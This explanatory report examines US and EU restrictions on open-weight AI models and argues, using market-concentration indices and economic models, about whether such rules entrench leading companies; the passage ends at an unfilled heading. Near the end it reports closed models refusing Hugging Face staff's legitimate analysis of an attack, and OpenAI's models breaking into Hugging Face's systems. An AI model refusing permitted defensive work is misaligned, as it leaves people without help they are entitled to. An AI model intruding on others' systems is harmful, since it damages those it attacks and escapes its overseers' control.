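# Restrictions on open-weight AI models and the concentration of power in leading companies and governments

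## What open weights are and which restrictions are in force or proposed

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta's Llama models are the best-known American example, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish weights. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers can use the model only through the developer's service. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have proposed, and in a few places passed, rules for the most capable AI models. Some of these rules are release restrictions, which forbid, delay, penalise or put conditions on the publication or use of weights. Supporters argue that a developer cannot take back a dangerous model after publishing it. Open-source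 advocates, some economists and civil-liberties groups reply that such rules would entrench a few companies and governments by protecting them from competitors who might displace them or limit their power.

### What a developer publishes

A language model is a long series of multiplications. Software converts text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the model's weights, layer after layer, and calculates a probability for each word or word-fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the weights by having the model predict the next fragment across trillions of examples, measuring each error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. The program that does the multiplying is short and mostly public, but producing the weights often costs the developer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with a copy of the weights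 file has the model.

Running an open-weight model requires enough memory to hold its weights. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Users commonly round each weight to half a byte, which loses some accuracy but shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes, small enough for a well-equipped workstation. DeepSeek's V3, published in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and needs a server full of data-centre chips. Many users of the large open-weight models therefore pay a hosting company to run them, and because the weights are public, several companies can compete to host the same model.

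Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model from its published weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It costs a tiny fraction of the original training run. A hospital can use it to adapt a model to its own records without sending those records to anyone. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, because a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights too. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that thirty-two companies and industry organisations signed a statement against premature restrictions in July 2026. Even so, the signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

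The developer of a closed model can log what customers ask, filter the answers, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. Others can still copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs and requires only access to the service. The signatories of the July statement defended distillation as a common development technique and asked policymakers to deal separately with unlawful extraction from closed models.

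Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source software licences, adopted a definition in October 2024 that also requires developers to publish their training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few prominent models qualify. DeepSeek attaches a permissive licence to its weights but does not publish its training data. Meta's Llama licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, a condition that an open-source licence could not include. The difference matters in law because the European Union grants its exemption only to models that meet conditions on both licence and documentation.

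### Two kinds of concentration

The claim that restrictions concentrate power runs together two things that can move separately. The first is market concentration, the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market's sales. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares, is 100² = 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. If three companies sell all access to AI models, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If a fourth company then enters by hosting open-weight models and wins a tenth of each rival's customers, the shares become 45, 27, 18 and 10 per cent, and the index falls to 2,025 + 729 + 324 + 100 = 3,178. A rule that drove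 the fourth company out would raise the index by 622 points, back to 3,800. The merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and a rise of more than 100 points from a merger as significant. By that standard, losing the open-weight company would increase concentration significantly, although the market was already highly concentrated with it.

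The index counts sales, so it misses companies that download a model and run it on their own machines without buying anything from a model vendor. Open weights could therefore hold down prices without appearing in the market share figures.

The other kind of concentration is government control, in which an official or agency decides who may build, sell or use AI. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index does not measure it. Twenty companies with 5 per cent of the market each give an index of 500, which indicates a very competitive market, but if all twenty need a permit from the same agency, that agency can shut any of them out. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models raised this concern in a market that already had few leading sellers. An agency might also use its licensing power to break up dominant companies, which would lower the index but increase the government's control.

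### From the licensing proposals of 2023 to the dispute of 2026

Licensing, under which a developer or model may operate only with a government's prior permission, entered the American debate in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing body in their legislative framework that September. Neither proposal became law. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president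 on telecommunications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Its staff weighed marginal risk, the harm that an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible, and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights yet. They advised the government to keep watching and be ready to act. In July 2026, while White House officials debated open-weight models, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta asked Washington to avoid broad limits (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*).

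### The restrictions, from lightest to heaviest

"Frontier model" ordinarily means one of the most capable models at the time, which is too vague for a company to know whether a statute covers it. Most legislators therefore rely on training compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 3,200 years on one chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 116 days on 10,000 such chips.

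| Kind of restriction | Instrument | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities | In force, voluntary |
| Disclosure and reporting | California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
| | New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
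| | Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Passed by the legislature |
| Graduated duties | EU AI Act | General-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | In force |
| Power to stop a release | FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | 10²⁶ operations | In House committees; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| | Senate draft of September 2026 | Models with "the most advanced capabilities" | No published text |
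| Licensing | National AI Charter Act | AI companies of any size | Framework, not a bill |
| Trade and procurement rules | Entity List, Pentagon list, chip controls | Named companies and countries | In force |

The US government's measure on model review is the mildest on the list. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June asks, but does not legally require, companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before full public release (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*).

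California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially changed model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act places similar requirements on large developers, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gave its starting date as 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions that Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill lists Illinois's SB 315 beside the California and New York laws. California's law does not ban publishing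 weights, but its definition of deployment includes giving others a model to modify or copy, so the developer of an open-weight frontier model must publish the same report as the developer of a closed one.

The federal bill in question is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. The lower parts of it are disclosure law with a larger apparatus, and the duties accumulate with size:

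- Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish a transparency report at each new deployment and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a risk framework, pay for an annual independent audit and register with the Commerce Department.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, the developer would retain a verification organisation for continuous assessment of whether its precautions are adequate.

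Registration here is close to licensing, since a large developer could not develop or deploy a frontier model without a current filing. But the Department could not refuse a complete filing, and only the verifiers would need a government licence. The Commerce official in charge could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so extending the law to small developers would require a new vote in Congress.

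The bill's count of operations includes the original training run and later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an existing model. A lawyer could therefore argue that a small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model already above 10²⁶ operations has made its own frontier model and must report on it. The bill leaves the criteria for a substantial modification to later regulation.

**The EU's duties and its open-source exemption.** The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties if the licence allows access, use, modification and distribution and if the weights, the architecture and instructions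 for use are public. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 narrow the exemption further by excluding models that the provider charges for. They also exclude models whose licences prohibit commercial use or cap the number of users, so releasing weights under a licence like Llama's does not qualify.

The exemption does not apply at all to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider can contest the presumption, but unless it succeeds, it must test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public. The most advanced models are well above the European threshold, so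 the exemption mainly benefits providers of smaller and older ones.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine a provider that does not comply.

The equivalent in the FRONTIER Act is an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce, who would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". In substance, this means a present or impending risk that the model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve a weapon, a crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It would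 last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would bear the burden of proof, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until there was a final one. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring ten years in prison.

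The definition of catastrophic risk contains a version of the marginal-risk test. It excludes information that the public can already find in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could rely on this exclusion by citing a textbook, but not by citing a rival's open-weight model. This baseline is stricter than the one the NTIA used in 2024, which included what other models already make possible.

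Obernolte and Trahan also limit the government's power in the same section. An emergency order would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. For people who worry about giving the state a point of control, the section would create the power they fear but also limit it.

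Senate negotiators were working on a looser proposal that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed these terms in September from a Reuters report that relied on unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the negotiations. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models of the relevant kind. All three chiefly sell closed models. No text has been published, so outsiders cannot tell how the draft would treat a company that publishes weights.

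In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a compulsory evaluation programme under the Department of Energy, in which developers would hand over code, training data and weights on request. Deploying a covered model without complying would be illegal, and the bill counts open-source release as deployment. This is close to licensing because developers would not need a permit but could not release a covered model while outside the programme.

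Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Seattle, proposed a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve charters for AI companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Charters would come up for renewal every ten years. High-risk systems would have to prove their safety in government testing facilities and obtain federal approval before release. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a university laboratory or a volunteer group that publishes weights would need a charter.

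Jayapal's plan also addresses market concentration most directly. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and one that used its dominance to suppress competitors could be ordered to break up. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, endorsed the plan. Such a licensing regime could lower market concentration, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, while giving Congress and one agency a veto over who may enter the industry.

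A stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by a system's abilities, such as speeding up AI research or continuing to run when someone tries to shut the system down, rather than by the number of computing operations.

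**Trade blacklists, procurement rules and export controls.** These measures are hard to rank by severity because they depend on a company's nationality or customers and have little to do with what a model can do. Of the restrictions now in force, they most affect the leading open-weight developers, many of which are Chinese. The Commerce Department's Entity List forbids exports of American technology to listed companies without a licence, and since January 2025 it has included Zhipu, which makes the open-weight GLM models. The listing restricts what Zhipu can buy but does not make it illegal for an American to download GLM. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, with which the Defense Department may not contract. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that this list now includes Tencent and Alibaba. A free download of Alibaba's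 Qwen is not obviously a contract with Alibaba, so the effect on published weights is uncertain. Some states have restricted the products themselves. Texas, for example, banned DeepSeek's app from government devices in January 2025.

Chip controls limit the compute that a Chinese company can use to train its next model, open or closed. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. A week later it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. The Department has controlled weights directly once, in its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, on the reasoning that controlling something already public does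 nothing. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

### Rules that name open weights and rules that reach them anyway

Few of these measures single out open weights, and those that do often treat them more leniently, as the EU exemption and the diffusion rule did. The FRONTIER Act lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can amount to a substantial modification, so a company that had sold a model as a closed service and later published its weights would owe a new transparency report if the release called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The company could meet this paperwork requirement on the day of release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill explicitly includes open-source release in its prohibition.

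Rules that apply to all models can burden open ones much more, because some duties can be met only if the developer still controls the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to promote in the new Congress, would require companies to keep a technical means of shutting down their AI systems. Jayapal's charters would let federal inspectors trigger such a shutdown. A developer can shut down a closed model by switching off its servers, but it cannot shut down copies of published weights on other people's machines. A duty that covered those copies would in effect forbid publication. The final text of SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

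The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the same difficulty, though they would cover a wide range of models. By default, an order would extend to any model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the named one, and to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, including by distillation. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who, with actual notice of the order, acts in concert with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights, whether in the United States or abroad, does not plainly fall in any of these groups. An order would end access to a closed model within hours, but for an open-weight model already in circulation it would stop the developer and leave most copies running. This gives officials who worry about a model a strong reason to act before its weights are released.

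### Congress after the November 2026 elections

None of the federal bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page showed no further action by early September. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

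They will do so under new majorities. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, so control of the committees and of both chambers' agendas changes hands in January. Two of the three negotiators of the Senate draft will lose their posts, Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee and Thune as majority leader. Democrats will be four seats short of the sixty votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and President Trump keeps his veto.

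There appears to have been no vote on the release of models since the election. The closest was the Senate's 73 to 25 vote on 9 November to advance a federal permitting bill, which Crowell & Moring include because it covers the energy costs of data centres. Congress may restrict chip exports before it acts on models. Members of both parties want the export restrictions in the year-end defence bill, and the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House have both backed the idea.

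As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed that clause at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Developers that hoped for one national rulebook may have to follow a federal law as well as the state ones. This would be hardest on small developers, who can least afford lawyers in several states, unless the thresholds exempted them.

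Some members of Congress also support open-weight models. In September, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones moved forward (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, was still asking lawmakers to keep open-weight models available (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). At the state level, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new members of Congress take their seats.

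## The case that restrictions entrench the largest AI companies

Rules about releasing AI models can protect the leading companies even if nobody wrote them for that purpose. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. He wrote that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. A regulator who demands such a guarantee can get it only by keeping the model itself from the public. Customers would then use a filtered service such as ChatGPT, while the company's staff could study the full model, retrain it and use it to build the next one. Howard expected this gap to widen with each generation. Licensing would widen it further,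 because newcomers would need permission to build anything as good as what the leaders already sell.

Howard thought that if AI progress levels off, the rules would give a few companies a valuable market, which would be a shame but tolerable. If AI instead becomes the most powerful technology in history, he thought the same rules would leave it in a few hands, and he feared violence over access to it. Most later versions of the argument concern the commercial harm, which is milder and easier to test.

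Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people signed in 2023, warned that a rush towards "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, said in a statement to a Senate forum on AI that restrictive licensing would turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers. Thirty economists and other experts, including the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin, signed Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*. They expected open-source AI to make it easier for new companies to enter and challenge incumbents, and they urged governments to promote it. They also acknowledged a "vigorous debate" over whether wider access helps malicious users.

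In a July 2024 post, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) similarly concluded that open-weight models could "drive innovation, reduce costs, increase consumer choice", as quoted by the AI Alliance, an industry group that favours open models. The FTC removed the post in 2025 (Bellan, *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*, 2025). The staff's conclusion supports the premise that open weights add competition, but it does not show that every restriction would remove much of that competition. Some advocates have also overstated what the rules would do. For instance, TechFreedom's *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024) described California's SB 1047 as a plan to license open-weight models, although the bill imposed duties and penalties and did not require developers to obtain permission.

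The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) had 32 signatories when Xinhua reported on it. Microsoft's copy lists more than two hundred, including Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models. The signatories compare AI with software in the 1980s, when open-source programmers challenged companies that kept their code secret. They argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications, and that customers who hold the weights can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one provider. They say a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They respond to concerns about the loss of control over released weights by arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to expand startups' and researchers' access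 to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, tie safeguards to demonstrated harms and avoid "premature restrictions". The letter contains no estimate of how much a restriction would raise prices or how many companies it would exclude.

### How a company can gain from a rule that also costs it money

Economists call the underlying idea raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss to drive out its competitors and profits only if they leave. A company that raises its competitors' costs can profit at once, even if they all survive, because they cut their output and it can then charge more or sell more. The paper's examples include government regulations and mandatory product standards, which may cost the dominant company almost nothing.

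Their model has one dominant company and many small competitors that take the market price as given. A strategy that raises everyone's costs pays if it lifts the market price by more than it lifts the dominant company's own average cost. The condition can be written as:

ΔAC < ΔMC × (1 − σ)η ÷ [(1 − σ)η + ε]

ΔAC is the rise in the dominant company's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in what it costs the small competitors to supply one more unit, and σ is the dominant company's market share. The other two symbols, η and ε, are elasticities. When the price rises by 1 per cent, the small competitors increase supply by η per cent and customers cut their purchases by ε per cent. If the dominant company has 60 per cent of the market, η is 2 and ε is 1, the fraction is 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.44. If a rule then adds $1 to the small competitors' cost of processing a million tokens (the word-fragments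 that a model reads and writes), the dominant company gains as long as its own cost rises by less than about 44 cents. If customers were more willing to do without, with ε at 4, the limit would be about 17 cents.

Thomas Krattenmaker and Steven Salop later turned the theory into a test for courts. A court would ask whether a company's conduct significantly raises its competitors' costs and, if so, whether the company can then raise prices above the competitive level. The second question matters because a rule may injure some competitors while enough others remain to keep prices down. American antitrust law generally protects companies that petition the government, so courts would rarely apply the test to lobbying for AI rules. The test is still useful for separating two claims that opponents of release restrictions often make together, that the restrictions raise competitors' costs and that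 they let the largest companies raise prices.

### Fixed compliance costs

Suppose a law costs every AI developer $10 million a year for auditors, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion and 50 per cent for one that brings in $20 million. If each company keeps 30 cents of every dollar of revenue after its other costs, the large one's profit falls from $3 billion to $2.99 billion, while the small one goes from a $6 million profit to a $4 million loss. At that margin, a company needs about $33 million in revenue to cover compliance, so an investor in a new developer would have to expect revenue above that level for it to make a profit.

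The large company might even want the law. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that a company can profit from a rise in fixed costs that hits it as hard as its competitors, provided that the rise drives one of them out. Suppose that, before fixed costs, three companies in a market would earn $56 million each, but two would earn $100 million each, a pattern that follows from the textbook model of companies that compete by choosing how much to produce. If each company's fixed costs are $40 million, all three make $16 million. A regulation that adds $17 million to each company's fixed costs makes a three-company market unprofitable. One company leaves, and the other two make $43 million each, even after paying the full cost of the regulation.

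This result holds only if the company that wants the regulation is confident that a competitor will leave the market, which is more plausible for a company with large cash reserves than for a startup. It also means that a large developer's compliance costs are poor evidence that a rule harms it. A large developer's support for a rule is not evidence of a plan to exclude competitors either, since a company that sincerely wanted safety rules would support them too.

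The arithmetic holds for any cost that stays the same as a company grows, but the current American laws and bills weaken the effect with thresholds. The company with $20 million in revenue in the example is too small for California's heavier duties or the FRONTIER Act's audits to apply. The argument is stronger against Jayapal's charter plan, which would require developers of every size to have a charter.

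Liability can act like a fixed cost too. In a 2024 post on SB 1047, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Howard wrote that if creators of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" will be able to make them. But if the law makes developers liable only when they are careless, a careful small company faces less risk than Howard describes, though it still has to pay lawyers to prove it was careful.

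### Duties that assume the developer still controls the model

The developer of an open-weight model cannot meet some duties, however much it spends. These include the shutdown duty in the AI Kill Switch Act and duties to monitor use, correct faults or recall a model. People who run downloaded weights send nothing back to the developer, and nobody has to install a corrected version. Duties that end at publication, such as testing a model or describing its risks, do not create this problem.

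Howard argued that an open-weight model trained in the same way and on the same data as an approved closed one could never offer the same guarantee, because anyone could fine-tune it for a new purpose. This argument holds if the law requires a guarantee, but many proposals require less. SB 1047 required reasonable care, and a court could find that a developer took reasonable care before publishing weights even though it could not control them afterwards.

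Restrictions on open-weight models favour closed developers over open ones, which is different from favouring large companies over small ones. Meta and Alibaba are very large and publish weights, and a startup that sold only a closed service would gain if a law stopped them from doing so. The entrenchment argument therefore also depends on the market leaders being mainly closed and on open-weight developers being their most important challengers. Reuters's list of American companies whose models the Senate draft might cover (Google, Anthropic and OpenAI) is consistent with the leaders being mainly closed.

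In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, disputes that control over a closed model provides much safety. He argues that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that dangerous users would go elsewhere, since two million open models already circulate and many of their developers are outside the US government's reach. He goes too far in claiming that dangerous users were never customers, because closed developers do find and suspend accounts that misuse their services. But if determined attackers can switch to models already in circulation, a rule that stops new American releases could weaken competition without preventing much harm.

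### The price limit that open models set

Open-weight models can hold down the price of closed ones even if few customers switch. A closed developer that charges too much gives its customers a reason to leave, and the most it can charge a given customer is:

highest price of the closed model = price of the open model + value of the closed model's better quality + cost of switching

Suppose a business uses a closed AI model to process letters from its customers. A hosting company would run an open-weight model for it at $1 per million tokens. The closed model makes fewer mistakes, which is worth $3 per million tokens to the business, and switching would cost 50 cents per million tokens, spread over the time the business expects to use the model. The closed model's developer can therefore charge up to $4.50 per million tokens before the business would do better to switch.

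Now suppose a law bans open-weight models of that quality, and the only alternative is an equally good closed model from a second company. The most the first company can charge becomes the second company's price plus 50 cents. If the second company charges $7, the first can charge $7.50, two-thirds more than before. A business that processes two billion tokens a month could then pay $15,000 instead of $9,000. But if the two companies compete hard and the second charges $2.50, the first can charge only $3, with or without the ban.

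The effect would be smaller if the law barred only Chinese models. If the best remaining American open-weight model also cost $1 but was worth $1 less to the business, the price limit would be $5.50. A ban on new releases would leave old weights in circulation, so the limit would rise gradually as closed models improved and the old open ones did not.

How much the option to switch to an open model constrains closed developers depends on how large the closed models' quality advantage is, how hard closed developers compete with one another, and how many customers could use an open model. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of its 2024 report, judged that open weights were unlikely to change competition much among developers of the most advanced models, because training costs keep most companies out. The agency expected more competition among businesses that build applications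 on top of the models. If open models lag too far behind the best closed ones, the quality term in the formula becomes so large that the limit hardly matters for difficult tasks, though it may still matter for routine ones such as sorting letters.

The Open Source Initiative warned in July 2026 that restrictions on Chinese open-weight models would push American startups towards a few closed services whose prices incumbents would set. Its *Openness Made All of This Possible* attributes the push for restrictions to these incumbents, which fits poorly with OpenAI and Google having signed the industry letter. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) draws an analogy with American tariffs on electric cars, which amounted to a ban on Chinese cars and led to higher prices and less choice. The analogy suits a ban on foreign models, which also removes sellers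 from the market, but it is a poor guide to rules that require testing or disclosure.

### Leaving a supplier

The price limit gives less protection to customers who have already built software around one closed model, because switching is expensive. If a startup would have to spend $200,000 to rewrite and retest its product for another model, its supplier can raise its total bill by nearly that much before switching saves money. As FTC chair, Lina Khan told founders in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator* (2024) that open-weight models make them less vulnerable to a sudden rise in the price of access. NTIA staff added that a closed developer may cut off a startup's access once the startup begins to compete with it.

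Suppliers can also change a product without changing its price. In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, recalled an Anthropic policy that could silently lower the quality of some answers if a customer appeared to be using the model to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objected mainly that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make, and he warned that AI research was moving towards a "permissioned frontier" that scientists could reach only by joining a few private companies. Rather than unconditional openness, he wanted a public research programme with enough computing power to work on the most capable models, because training one now costs billions of dollars. This suggests he thinks preventing release restrictions would be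 only part of what is needed.

A customer who downloads a model's weights can inspect the model, run it offline and keep one version indefinitely, because the developer cannot take it away. The Brookings commentary gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. The staff then turned to Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened. They needed help urgently, and another closed supplier might also have refused. This single case does not show how often closed models fail customers in this way.

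Krikorian advises developers to keep an open model connected to their software and ready to use, even if they mainly pay for a closed one. This makes it easier to leave and makes the threat to leave believable. He also thinks much of the lock-in has moved from the model to the harness, the surrounding software that stores a user's history and controls what the model may do. A company can run an open model inside a harness that is hard to leave, and a law that left open weights unrestricted would not solve that problem.

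Open developers can also lock customers in. Khan warned of companies that use openness to attract users and then close their products, and of licences that stop users from competing with the developer. Weights already published under a permissive licence remain usable, but if the developer closes its next model, users are left with an ageing one. The claim that restrictions increase lock-in is therefore stronger if customers would otherwise have several good open models to choose from.

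### A formal model of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study how developers respond to rules that reward openness, such as the EU's exemption for open-source models, rather than to bans. In the game, one company develops a general-purpose AI model with performance α₀, and a second, specialist company can fine-tune it to a higher performance, α₁. The regulator announces an openness threshold, θ, from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public with no limits on use), and a penalty, p, that represents the compliance costs of any model below the threshold.

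The two companies bargain over the revenue, the developer chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. Greater openness makes fine-tuning cheaper but shifts the cost of running the model to the specialist. The developer loses sales revenue and gains some reputation. At the point where it is indifferent between opening its model just enough to meet the threshold and keeping it closed, the following holds:

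p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the reputational gain from openness (not the demand elasticity above) and c is the cost of running the model. The right-hand side is the developer's loss from opening the model to the threshold, after subtracting the gain in reputation and the saving on running costs. If the penalty is smaller than this loss, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty.

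A rule that penalizes developers whose models fall below an openness threshold can leave a model no more open than before, while the developer pays the penalty and the specialist adapting the model receives a smaller share of the revenue. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the developer withdraws the model and nobody benefits. More moderate rules can help when the base model is weak. In that case, Qiu and colleagues found combinations of threshold and penalty that left both companies better off, because the specialist improved the model enough to increase their joint revenue. When the base model is strong, such a rule can at most transfer value from the developer to the specialist.

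The EU exemption looks weaker in this light because it does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The developer of one of the strongest models therefore avoids none of those duties by publishing the weights. In the formula, p is the same whether the model is open or closed, so the rule gives the developer no reason to open it.

The specialist's part of the model can also be used to roughly estimate the effect of a ban. The specialist's best response is to raise performance from α₀ to α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2, where ω is the openness the developer has chosen. If α₀ is 1, δ is one half and c is 0.01, the specialist improves performance by about 19 per cent when the AI model is half open, but by only about 0.25 per cent when openness is 0.01, close to fully closed. The loss would fall first on companies that adapt models and on their customers, though closed developers sell some fine-tuning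 services that would reduce it. The calculation also holds the revenue split fixed, whereas in the full model the companies would renegotiate it.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits competing developers and safety harms and treats openness as a single number. They also cite earlier work by Xu and colleagues in which partial openness can leave developers, specialists and consumers all worse off than no openness, because early specialists hold back investment. Whether a ban would strengthen the leading developer depends on how closed developers would compete without open models, but Qiu and colleagues leave competition among developers to future research.

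## The case that restrictions give governments too much control

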